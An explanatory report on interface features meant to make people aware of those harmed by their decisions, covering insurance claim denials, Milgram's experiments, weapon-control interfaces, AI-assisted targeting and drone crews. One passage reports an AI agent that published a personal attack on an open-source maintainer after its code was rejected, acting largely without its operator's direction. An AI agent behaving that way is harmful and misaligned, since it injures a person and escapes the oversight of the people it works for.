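# Interface designs intended to restore moral proximity to consequences

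## What it means to bring people closer to the harm they cause

Interface designs intended to restore moral proximity are features of screens, forms and control systems meant to keep users aware of the people an action will affect and of their own part in it. Examples include a patient's photograph beside a medical image and a box where the user must write a reason before an order goes through. Interest in such features comes from a worry that people find it easier to do harm through a screen, a weapon system or software than face to face.

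The American health insurer Cigna is a well-documented but disputed case. In late 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. In a letter signed by one of its doctors, Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". ProPublica, which investigated with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that a Cigna system called PXDX compared each claim with a list of approved pairings of procedure and diagnosis and flagged the mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds over each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial.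 He won only when an outside reviewer read his record, seven months after the test.

Cigna contests much of this. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out both sides' positions in a proposed class action. The patients' lawyers describe "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna replies that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approved a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PXDX is an "algorithm". The court threw out the main claim for benefits but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed. Under the timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties will still be filing briefs on class certification in March 2027, so a ruling on the facts is some way off.

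If the former employees are right, the doctors saw only a row in a batch, not the patient, and the software had already picked out the claim for denial, so a doctor could easily feel that the decision was not theirs. In this report, moral proximity means how fully a person deciding on an act perceives both the people it affects and their own part in it.

A person can know that their actions affect real people and still take no part in the decision that harms them. In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of Matplotlib, a charting library, who had rejected its code. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, such as running commands or sending messages. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints the maintainer's account and a statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The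 operator knew that real people were involved, because the agent had been reporting their comments, but usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies having ordered the post or read it before it was published. Nobody has verified this, and the maintainer puts the odds that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%. If the operator's account is true, a photograph of the maintainer would have helped little, because the operator had left the decision to the agent.

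Moral disengagement and automation bias can both contribute when people cause harm through an interface. Moral disengagement is Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off self-censure so that they can act against their own standards, for instance by telling themselves that a superior carries the blame. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, cites an experiment in which 39 of 40 people followed at least one wrong automated directive although they could have checked it against their instruments. Cummings also coined "moral buffer" for an interface or process that lets users distance themselves from harm they cause. The difference between disengagement and automation bias matters for design because a disengaged user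 has silenced an objection, while a user with automation bias may not have one. Reminding the latter that a patient is human does not show them that the computer is wrong.

### Milgram's proximity conditions

The best-known evidence that closeness restrains people comes from the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, one step stronger each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In four of the conditions Milgram changed how close the learner was. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts against the original handwritten data sheets:

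| Where the learner was | Went to 450 volts | Refused at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 of 40 (65%) | 35% |
| Next room, cries audible | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 37.5% |
| Same room | 16 of 40 (40%) | 60% |
| Same room, with the participant holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) | 70% |

These counts correct a figure in Cummings, who writes that 70% of participants refused when the learner was "in sight", against 35% when the learner was remote. The 70% comes from the touch condition, in which participants had to press the learner's hand onto the plate. When the learner was merely in the room, 60% refused. The error is small, but it makes interfaces look more effective than the evidence suggests, because a screen can provide sight and sound but not touch.

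Adding the learner's cries changed the number of participants who went to the maximum shock by only one person in 40. But the condition without cries was not silent, because the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts. In a pilot study with no sound at all, every participant went to the maximum, according to Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, a textbook table. So even a faint signal may matter a good deal when the alternative is none.

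Milgram suggested that moving the learner into the room might have affected participants because visible suffering arouses empathy. He also suggested that the learner could now watch the participant, which may bring shame, and became a possible ally against the experimenter. Of these effects, a photograph on a screen can produce only empathy. People can also choose not to look. In early sessions, when the learner was dimly visible through silvered glass, participants often turned their heads away and kept pressing the switches.

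In another of Milgram's conditions, the participant read out the questions while a second "teacher", also an actor, worked the switch. The learner was as near and as audible as in the standard version, yet 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 conditions, with 740 participants, in a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a set-up changes the odds of an outcome when the other features are held constant. Closeness to the learner and a direct role in giving the shock each independently predicted less obedience. Handing the switch to somebody else multiplied the odds of going to 450 volts by about nine. That estimate comes from a single condition, in which participants also sat with a fellow teacher who complied. The fellow teacher's example may explain some of the effect, since 29 of 40 participants in another condition went to the end when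 two actors playing fellow teachers urged them on.

In Milgram's experiments, distance weakened people's resistance to an experimenter who was pushing them, but it did not by itself make them cruel. When participants chose the shock level themselves, with the learner still in the next room, only one in 40 went to the top. In the pooled analysis, features of the experimenter explained about as much of the variation as features of the learner and the learner's relation to the participant. Employers can apply similar pressure. ProPublica found that Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled. Showing those doctors a photograph of each patient would not have removed that pressure.

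There are good reasons to treat Milgram's exact percentages with caution. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and tape recordings show the experimenter going well beyond the script. Milgram also ran his conditions one after another, a problem Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb avoided by randomly assigning 160 people to four room layouts within one experiment. For ethical reasons, they ended it at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that 57 of 80 people (71%) obeyed every instruction with the learner in the room, compared with 70 of 80 (88%) with the learner elsewhere. Closeness therefore seems to reduce obedience, although most people still obeyed to the end in front of the person they believed they were hurting.

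### Four kinds of design

Designers cannot put the patient in the doctor's office, so they change the interface. Their attempts fall into four kinds, each based on a different guess about where the decision goes wrong. The right-hand column gives a hypothetical example of each in a claims system like Cigna's.

| Design | What it is meant to change | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| Victim-salient display: an element that shows the person an action will affect | Whether the user perceives a person at all | The patient's photograph beside the claim |
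| Consequence preview: a display, before an action, of what it will bring about | Whether the user connects the click with its result | "This batch will leave 50 people with bills of about $350 each" |
| Confirmation friction: an added step between choosing an action and carrying it out | Whether the user stops to think before a habit completes itself | A ten-second delay on "submit" |
| Accountability prompt: a request to sign, promise, give a reason or expect to justify a decision | Whether the user sees the decision as their own | A typed reason for each denial, under the doctor's name |

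Each guess can be wrong. A photograph helps only if the user had lost sight of the person, and a preview only if the user did not already know the outcome or had stopped thinking about it. Confirmation friction is the most indirect of the four, because it gives users time but doesn't ensure that they spend it thinking about the patient. Repetition can weaken all four through habituation, in which people respond less to a signal they meet again and again without consequence. Real products also tend to combine these designs. A pop-up that shows a face, states a cost and asks for a signature may well work, but a trial of the whole package cannot show which part was responsible.

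### Telling a safeguard from a ritual

Studies of these designs measure success by very different outcomes, which can be ranked from lowest to highest. The lowest is reported feelings, as when the doctor says the photograph made the patient seem more real. The second is effort, such as spending a minute on a file instead of a second. The third is decisions, meaning the doctor turns down some of the proposed denials. The highest is reduced harm, which here would mean fewer patients paying bills that the insurer owed.

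Evidence of an effect at one level does not establish an effect at the next. A doctor who feels moved may still sign the denial. A doctor who reads for a full minute may reach the same answer, and a doctor who rejects some denials may pick the wrong ones. The top level is also the hardest to observe. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so neither the doctor nor anyone counting errors would learn of most mistakes.

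In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) had 40 participants teach the learner the material before testing him, on the theory that they would then feel partly responsible for his mistakes. Another 40 only tested him. The experimenter had to prod the first group significantly more often to keep them going, which supports the claim that teaching made people more reluctant. Refusals were also more common among those who taught, at 9 of 40 compared with 4 of 40, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in so small a sample, so the study leaves open whether teaching made more people stop.

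Predictions of behaviour are even less trustworthy than reported feelings. Psychiatrists who read Milgram's protocol in advance underestimated the rate of full obedience by a factor of about 500.

At the level of decisions, one number is not enough. The harmful-approval rate is the share of harmful actions put to a person that the person lets through. The legitimate-approval rate is the share of harmless actions that the person lets through. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 requests, 20 of them harmful and 80 harmless:

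| Added step | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| One that makes the reviewer refuse everything | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| One that makes the reviewer twice as reluctant across the board | 8 of 20 (40%) | 38 of 80 (47.5%) |
| One that helps the reviewer tell the two apart | 8 of 20 (40%) | 74 of 80 (92.5%) |

The step that makes the reviewer refuse everything has the lowest harmful-approval rate, but it also shuts the system down. The last two steps have the same harmful-approval rate, and only the second column shows that one made the reviewer timid while the other made the reviewer more discerning. In practice, the first two kinds of result rarely last, because people who cannot get their work done find a way around whatever is blocking them.

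In Milgram's experiments, every order to raise the voltage was an order to do harm, so refusal was always the right answer. A participant who had become generally uncooperative would have scored as well as one who had weighed the learner's pain. Because the experiments included no harmless orders for comparison, the proximity results are of limited use to a designer whose users handle mostly harmless requests.

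A step can also leave both rates unchanged. Here, a ritual means a step that people complete without changing what they decide. It may take time or produce a signature that is later used to assign blame, but the same actions go through. Rituals are hard to spot from outside because they look like safeguards. The Cigna system, for example, already had a confirmation step and a doctor's name at the foot of the letter. A time as short as 1.2 seconds is grounds for suspicion. A direct test would count the flagged claims that doctors declined to deny, but the spreadsheet ProPublica saw counts only the denials.

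## Moral buffers in weapon control interfaces

Mary Cummings, writing at MIT in 2004 and 2006, worried that moral buffers could detach operators from the harm they cause, even if they never chose to distance themselves. A soldier who persuades himself that the enemy is less than human has to make an effort to silence his conscience. A moral buffer reduces that effort because the equipment already keeps the victim out of sight and seems to make the decision. Cummings therefore describes buffers as "conduits" for moral disengagement, distinct from the disengagement itself. She argues that interfaces make the harm remote, that automation gives operators little feedback about what it is doing, and that operators come to treat the computer as the authority behind the decision.

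### How a buffer is supposed to form

In the mid-2000s, American forces could fire missiles from more than 1,000 miles away, and newer weapons would let them redirect a missile in flight to a new target within minutes. Older missiles needed months of planning, and nobody could change their course after launch. Cummings feared that faster retargeting would cost commanders the deliberation that long planning had allowed.

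She relies on Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist who ranks ways of killing by range, from hand-to-hand combat to bombers and artillery, and argues that resistance to killing falls as distance grows. Grossman reports many refusals to fire among soldiers at close quarters and almost none among those who fire from afar. He adds that video screens and thermal sights create a "mechanical" distance. This pattern suggests that distance matters, but soldiers at close quarters also differ from missile crews in other ways, such as the danger they face and how closely officers can watch them. Milgram's experiments isolated the effect of distance better and also suggest that it weakens resistance, though they did not involve a screen.

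Cummings accepts that police officers, doctors and soldiers need some emotional distance to do their jobs, but she objects to technology that makes killing more palatable.

The claim about feedback applies even when the operator cares a great deal. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several cancer patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. A technician could mistype a setting, correct it on the screen and start the treatment at a lethal dose. The only warning was an ambiguous "Malfunction 54" message. When automation acts on its own and reports little, people are also more likely to treat it as having intentions. Airline pilots, for example, ask "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" about their flight computers.

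An operator who sees the computer as an agent can also give it some of the blame. Cummings cites interviews in which 29 male computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. She suggests that people treat the interface as another member of the group and pass responsibility to it as they do to colleagues. But the interviews recorded only students' opinions, which are weak evidence of how operators behave when they have a decision to make.

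Cummings's hospital example shows how authority might pass to a machine without anyone planning it. APACHE, short for Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, estimates when an illness is so advanced that treatment would be futile. It predicts well for groups of patients but less well for individuals, and its designers recommend that doctors use it only for advice. Cummings argues that after a long run of accurate predictions, doctors could come to treat the advice as a rule of thumb and then as the default. A doctor could then feel that the computer had turned off the life support. She presents this as a possibility and cites no hospital where it happened. The doctor may be standing at the patient's bedside, so if a moral buffer can form there, it does not need physical distance, and a design that only makes the patient more visible would not remove it.

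### Ten seconds to object

Cummings's clearest military example is the Patriot air-defence system. During the Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. She dates the losses to 2004, but the US Army report she relies on is from 2003. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, which otherwise stood. This is the reverse of confirmation friction, because the operators had to take an extra step to stop the harmful action, not to carry it out. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training in a very complex system.

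Cummings also discusses the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Its controllers believed that the plane was descending towards them when it was climbing away. The display did not show how fast the plane was climbing or descending, so they had to work it out from successive readings, in their heads or on scratch pads, during a battle.

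She argues that both disasters involve more than bad usability. But they are weak evidence for a moral buffer, because neither shows that the operators felt less responsible. The operators had poor information and very little time, which would mislead a conscientious person too. A controller who thinks a fighter is diving at the ship may feel entirely responsible for the crew and fire for that reason.

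### Advice without a trial

Cummings gives designers three main recommendations. She did not test any of them experimentally, and the research she draws on concerns other settings.

| Advice | What it rests on | What she leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Put as few people as possible into each decision | Research on "social loafing", in which people feel less responsible for a task in a group than alone | Whether sharing a decision through a computer has the same effect on moral responsibility |
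| Automate less, so that operators stay involved | Research linking involvement to better awareness of the situation | Whether a more involved operator also feels more answerable or refuses more often |
| Leave out playful elements | Her own reading of one military planning tool | Whether such elements change any decision |

The first piece of advice has an obvious drawback, since a second person may dilute responsibility but may also spot a mistake. Cummings accepts that the second piece of advice increases the operator's workload, but argues that good decisions matter more than efficient ones. She also concedes that accountability will mostly come from an organisation's structure and policies. Her article doesn't test the advice itself. The closest it comes is citing someone else's experiment, in which people were less prone to automation bias when they had to justify their choices.

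The third piece of advice is based on a planning tool that helps officers commit weapons, ships, planes and troops to a mission. Its help feature is a cheerful dog, and Cummings argues that such a harmless-looking figure could further detach planners from the deaths they are planning. She anticipates the objection that planners are already under great stress and that a friendlier screen avoids adding to it, but replies only that making the task seem more "fun" is the wrong way to reduce stress.

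That answer is fair for the cartoon dog, because a plain question mark would offer the same help without making the screen any grimmer. It is less convincing against the general objection, because a designer who wants to restore moral proximity will usually go beyond removing a cartoon and add something distressing, such as pictures of people near the target. The extra stress would be real and could make decisions worse. Cummings gives no evidence about how much stress an operator can take before that happens.

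### An experiment with a delivery drone

It is easier to test whether people feel less responsible when software narrows their choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone online.

Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. After 30 seconds, a tone signalled a problem, such as strong wind, a broken camera or an obstacle. When the video stopped, six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

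In the first nine rounds, a single action would save the drone, and the AI always left that action available. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and felt less knowledgeable about it. Having more than two options made no significant difference, so even a small choice was enough to keep the feeling of responsibility at its usual level.

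The one-option group also decided fastest and most accurately. But the experiment's design guaranteed that accuracy, because the only action available in the scored rounds was the correct one. Direct comparisons between the other groups found no significant differences in accuracy. Removing wrong options therefore clearly helped only when it left participants with no choice.

This supports Cummings's claim that people who can only go along with a machine feel less answerable for what follows. It gives much weaker support to her further claim that they shift responsibility to the computer. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but their results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. Ratings of the AI developer's responsibility did not differ.

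It's also doubtful that the one-option group was deceiving itself. Its members could press the only active button or reject it, and neither would have saved the drone in the last round, so it was reasonable for them to take little of the blame. It's stranger that people who had picked from several actions felt more responsible for the crash, since none of those actions could have prevented it either. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on appearing to have a choice, whether or not the choice could change anything.

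A designer could add a decoy option, which would make operators feel accountable and make them easy to blame without giving them any more control. Faas and colleagues rightly warn against such "pseudo-choices". In the experiment, rejecting every action was a pseudo-choice because it could not save the drone, and participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

In *Give Me a Choice*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) found that people with one option felt less autonomous and thought the task less meaningful than those with a choice. Both gaps widened over the ten rounds, which suggests that the effect may grow with longer use. Among participants with a choice, those who felt more autonomous also chose correctly more often. Causation could run either way, since saving the drone may make people feel in control. All four groups also had to explain their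 reasoning in writing after every decision, a kind of accountability prompt that may have raised their sense of responsibility.

The experiment cannot show much about killing. The drone carried parcels, its crash hurt nobody even in the simulation, and no superior pushed for a particular action. The researchers measured how people felt about an accident afterwards, not whether they would refuse to cause harm. The AI's restrictions never ruled out the right action in the nine scored rounds, so participants had no chance to catch the sort of mistake that matters most with a weapon, when the only action offered is wrong.

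### Keeping the operator able to judge

Giving people a real choice helps only if they can see what is at stake. In *Design for Responsibility* (2015), Tjerk de Greef and Alex Leveringhaus want to protect moral perception, roughly the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation. Their "partnership architecture" pairs a weapon operator with an electronic partner, software meant to support the operator's judgement while leaving responsibility with the human. One can imagine such software alerting the operator that a target is close to a hospital.

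A partner of this kind would address Cummings's complaint about sparse feedback, but it could make the problem of authority worse. An operator who gets used to the software's warnings may start to treat the absence of one as clearance to fire. Whether that happens would depend on how often the software misses something and whether the operator finds out.

Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts from the more basic requirement that the operator can control the weapon at all. Her study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) draws on technical literature and expert interviews. It identifies three properties that an interface should support: observability, which means the operator can monitor the system's status; predictability, which means the operator understands how the system behaves; and directability, which means the operator can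 influence it.

The operator also needs to understand the scene outside. Puscas uses a standard account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. A commander might notice several enemy aircraft, see that they threaten the mission and work out where they are likely to attack. The interface can help with the last step. In one of her examples, the operator enters a target's coordinates and the system responds with its own assessments, including one of collateral damage. The accuracy of this consequence preview is limited by the system's information about who is there.

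Puscas is sceptical that a better screen can keep people alert. Humans cannot sustain attention while watching a machine that nearly always works, and the more reliable the automation, the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Proposed remedies include messages prompting the operator to check the system's status, and tasks such as searching the scene for particular objects or anomalies. One expert told her that the real answer is to give operators meaningful work. This is consistent with Cummings's advice to automate less, though the reason here is attention rather than conscience.

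Official rules focus on clarity. A 2012 US Defense Department directive requires interfaces for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give traceable feedback on system status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Puscas warns that designers may mistake "clear" for "simple". Many specialists believe that simplifying the display of a complex system merely hides the complexity from the user.

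Simplification sometimes helps. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera", so designers removed direct control over roll, pitch and yaw to let them concentrate on what they needed to see. But the directive's requirements mostly concern the machine, so an interface could meet all of them without giving the operator any information about the people at the target.

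### Maven and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, on a very large scale. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google worked on the project until employees protested, and the data company Palantir then replaced it as the main industry partner. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that users plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which turns hours or days of work into minutes.

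According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day averages one target about every 86 seconds, though each decision could have taken longer, since many people presumably worked in parallel and may have prepared some targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing targets is "exceedingly small", but he gave no measurement. Without review times or a count of rejected targets, outsiders cannot tell how effective the human review was.

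One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. In May, Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

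In July, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to release its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the document would not be released until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published the findings by 26 November.

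The public knows about the inquiry only from leaks. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) cites officials who told Bloomberg that the unreleased review blamed the same three factors, as well as staffing cuts.

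Other reports emphasise different causes. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the military's systems did not share information. Semafor's sources blame humans, not AI. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

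Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, while retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Both could be true, since software can propose a target from an old record and a person can approve it. EconoTimes notes that AI's part in the strike remains unresolved, with the Pentagon's inquiry still unpublished.

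Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, reports that the mission rejected the idea that a strike on a military site had accidentally hit the neighbouring school. The mission concluded that the Americans had aimed at the school building and classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack. This conclusion does not establish whether the people who selected the building knew that it was a school.

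None of these accounts shows that Maven's interface made anyone feel less responsible, so the strike is not evidence for Cummings's moral buffer. If the leaked explanations are right, a display that emphasized victims might well have failed too, because it would have used the same outdated record and shown the reviewer a military compound. A preview of civilian deaths could have falsely reassured the reviewer for the same reason. Comparing old and new satellite images would have been more useful, since it could have revealed that children were there.

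Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. In his view, the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for their AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

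## What drone crews see, and what it does to them

Crews of armed drones usually see the results of their strikes, so their experience is a test of whether seeing the victim restrains people who kill from far away. The American-built Predator (MQ-1) and Reaper (MQ-9) carry cameras that can follow one person for hours or days. A pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon, while a sensor operator controls the camera and, if necessary, guides the missile with a laser. Both may be thousands of miles from the target. They watch the missile hit and often keep watching the site to see who comes for the body.

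### Blips or faces

Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer who has flown both fighters and drones, objects that the many critics who assumed screens would turn killing into a game relied mostly on supposition. In *Distance in War*, he describes a 2010 article by Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est, who called drone operators "cubicle warriors". They argued that operators shoot at blips on a screen without being fully aware that the blips are people, and that operators who grew up with video games may notice little difference between playing one and firing a real weapon. They believed this leads to moral disengagement. Another critic, Laurie Calhoun, compared killing by drone to shopping on Amazon.

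In *Drones, information technology, and distance* (2013), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh accepts part of the critics' case. He starts from Aristotle's view that people are fully responsible only if they know what they are doing. The crew that bombed Hiroshima saw a flash and a mushroom cloud but no burning people, so in one sense they did not know what they had done. He argues that each new long-range weapon has hidden more of the opponent's face and body, and so weakened a barrier to killing.

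Drone cameras restore some of the moral proximity that distance removes. Crews spend far more time watching than shooting, and as they watch they make up stories about the people below. The operator comes to see the target as someone with a face, a body and a family, and can imagine being in the target's place. Coeckelbergh calls this "empathic bridging". He suggests that a camera bought to help kill people could even become an "anti-killing technology".

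Coeckelbergh's evidence comes from press interviews. One Reaper pilot described seeing parents with their children, and kids playing soccer. A CIA drone operator said that when he used to drop bombs he had no idea whom he hit, but that now he could see men playing with their children and, after the strike, women weeping. Coeckelbergh admits that media reports are a limited source and that empathic bridging does not seem to stop crews from killing. Even if he is right about what crews feel, seeing people on camera may not save lives.

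### What crews said about their first kill

Campo investigated the dispute by interviewing drone crews. His full study included 111 American pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed someone with a drone. The interviews averaged 50 minutes. He asked them what they had felt before and after their first strike, whether the feelings lasted, and whether other strikes had affected them differently.

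All 111 crew members rejected the idea that their job was a video game. All but three remembered physical signs of nerves, such as shaking hands or a racing heart, before their first strike. Eighty-two (74%) reported a significant emotional response to their first kill. It was at least partly positive for 63 and at least partly negative for 36, so 17 felt both. Typically, they were proud of having protected soldiers on the ground and sad about having taken a life. Seven said the negative feelings had disrupted their work or home life, and all seven had joined the drone force without holding another Air Force job first.

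These answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that operators see only blips. However, the crews were speaking from memory, to a fellow officer, about a comparison that many of them found insulting. A few described experiences that partly fit the comparison. One operator said that gathering intelligence felt like a game until the crew prepared to strike. Fourteen said they sometimes or frequently felt mentally disconnected from combat, although 13 of them had reacted to their first kill. One crew member welcomed the distance: "I want to be disconnected. It helps me prevent the remorse." That is close to moral disengagement as Bandura describes it, in someone who knew that the target was human.

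Campo's results also cast some doubt on empathic bridging. He asked crews who had followed a target for more than a day whether they had formed a personal connection with the target. None said they had, and none recalled a particular reaction to killing someone they had tracked for a long time. Crews who had carried out strikes with high-definition video, a recent upgrade, did not report different reactions. One said the gore was more visible "but it didn't bother me".

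The circumstances of the strike made a much bigger difference:

| Type of strike | Reported negative emotions | Reported disruption to work or home life |
|---|---|---|
| First strike, without the circumstances below | 27.9% | 5.5% |
| Friendly troops in danger | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Actual or narrowly avoided collateral damage | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| Actual or narrowly avoided unintended casualties | 72.7% | 27.3% |

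Campo withholds the number of strikes in the last three rows for operational reasons, but says the samples were small. The differences in negative emotion were statistically significant, but those in disruption were not. Crews seem to have reacted more to what the strike did, or nearly did, than to how clearly or how long they had seen the target.

Campo's study is weak evidence that a picture of the victim has no effect. Everyone in the study had live video, so he could compare a clear picture only with a clearer one. He also set a demanding standard by asking about "deep personal knowledge, or intimate connection". Several interviewees felt sorry for a dead man's family, and one remarked that the children on the ground looked like his own, but people can feel that way without any bond with the man they killed. Some may also have been reluctant to tell another officer that they had grown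 attached to an enemy.

British crews described more closeness to their targets. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* (2018) draws on 90 interviews from the Royal Air Force's Reaper community: 45 with serving crew, 21 with former crew and 24 with spouses or partners. The paradox is that aircrew had never been so far from their targets, yet at full zoom they saw about as much as a First World War pilot firing from 100 yards. One pilot described watching a man for weeks, learning when he ate and went to the mosque, and seeing him play with his children. After the strike, the crew watched the family receive his body.

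Crew members' reactions varied widely. In 2016 Lee sat behind a sensor operator who held his breath while he guided a missile onto a man on a motorbike, then exclaimed that his heart was beating out of his chest. Another very experienced crew member said he felt "absolutely cold" when he struck a human target. Lee thinks that people's natural capacity for empathy explains part of the difference, but he did not measure it.

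Lee's historical example shows that people can see a target up close without thinking about the person in it. James McCudden, a British fighter ace, shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards in January 1918. In his account, he called his opponent "the Hun" and described the wreckage but not the crew. Lee notes that Bandura similarly criticizes American drone crews for calling strikes "touchdowns" and "jackpots". Even when a camera brings crews closer to the people they target, such language can restore some of the distance.

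### Trauma and moral injury

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is the best-known possible harm of this work. Campo cites a 2014 survey of 1,084 drone operators, led by Wayne Chappelle of the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, in which 4.3% reported a pattern of PTSD symptoms of moderate to extreme severity. For comparison, the survey gives a rate of 4–18% among people returning from the battlefield and a projected lifetime risk of 8.7% for Americans in general. The battlefield rate is the fairer comparison, because lifetime risk exceeds the share of people who are ill at any one time. Drone crews are near the bottom of the battlefield range.

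The average may hide differences among respondents. Campo points out that the survey combined aircrew with support staff, such as intelligence officers, and did not separate out those who had killed. It also measured how people felt at the time, so it would have missed anyone who had suffered badly and recovered. Lee gives a PTSD rate of 6.9% for British personnel who served on the ground in Afghanistan between 2007 and 2009. His interviews suggested that Reaper crews were not very different, but he calls that evidence anecdotal.

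Such surveys cannot show whether the harm comes from seeing violence or from having caused it. Lowe and Gire (2012), in *In the Mind of the Predator*, tried to separate the two with 30 participants at the Virginia Military Institute, aged 19 to 26. One group carried out seven missile strikes in a flight-combat video game, with radio chatter playing in their headphones, and then watched a video of the aftermath of a Predator strike. The other group only watched the video. Both groups then completed the Impact of Event Scale-Revised, a questionnaire that measures distress about a specific event. The group that played the game averaged 11.20 and the group that only watched averaged 8.53, a gap of 0.9 standard deviations.

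The result fits the idea that taking part makes the same footage harder to watch, and it counts against the claim that games necessarily numb people. But the players took part one at a time while the viewers sat together in a classroom, so the setting could explain some of the gap. Excitement left over from the game could also explain some of it, because Lowe and Gire had no group that played a non-violent game before the video. They measured distress but gave no one the chance to refuse to fire.

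PTSD also doesn't cover everything crews describe. Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's own moral standards. Lee describes events that could cause it, though he does not diagnose anyone. A pilot called Johnny (all the names are pseudonyms) was watching over soldiers when a bomb hidden under a puddle blew up their vehicle. Jamie, a mission intelligence coordinator, took part in a strike that hit a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives and also killed several civilians. He and the crew had followed the rules and used the best intelligence available, and they then watched for hours as people removed the bodies. Eighteen hours after returning from a school trip with children, sensor operator Simmo watched a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing to stop it.

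In two of these three cases, the crew had not harmed anyone but had watched on camera as other people committed violence. A display meant to show users the results of their own actions would not need to show them violence by others.

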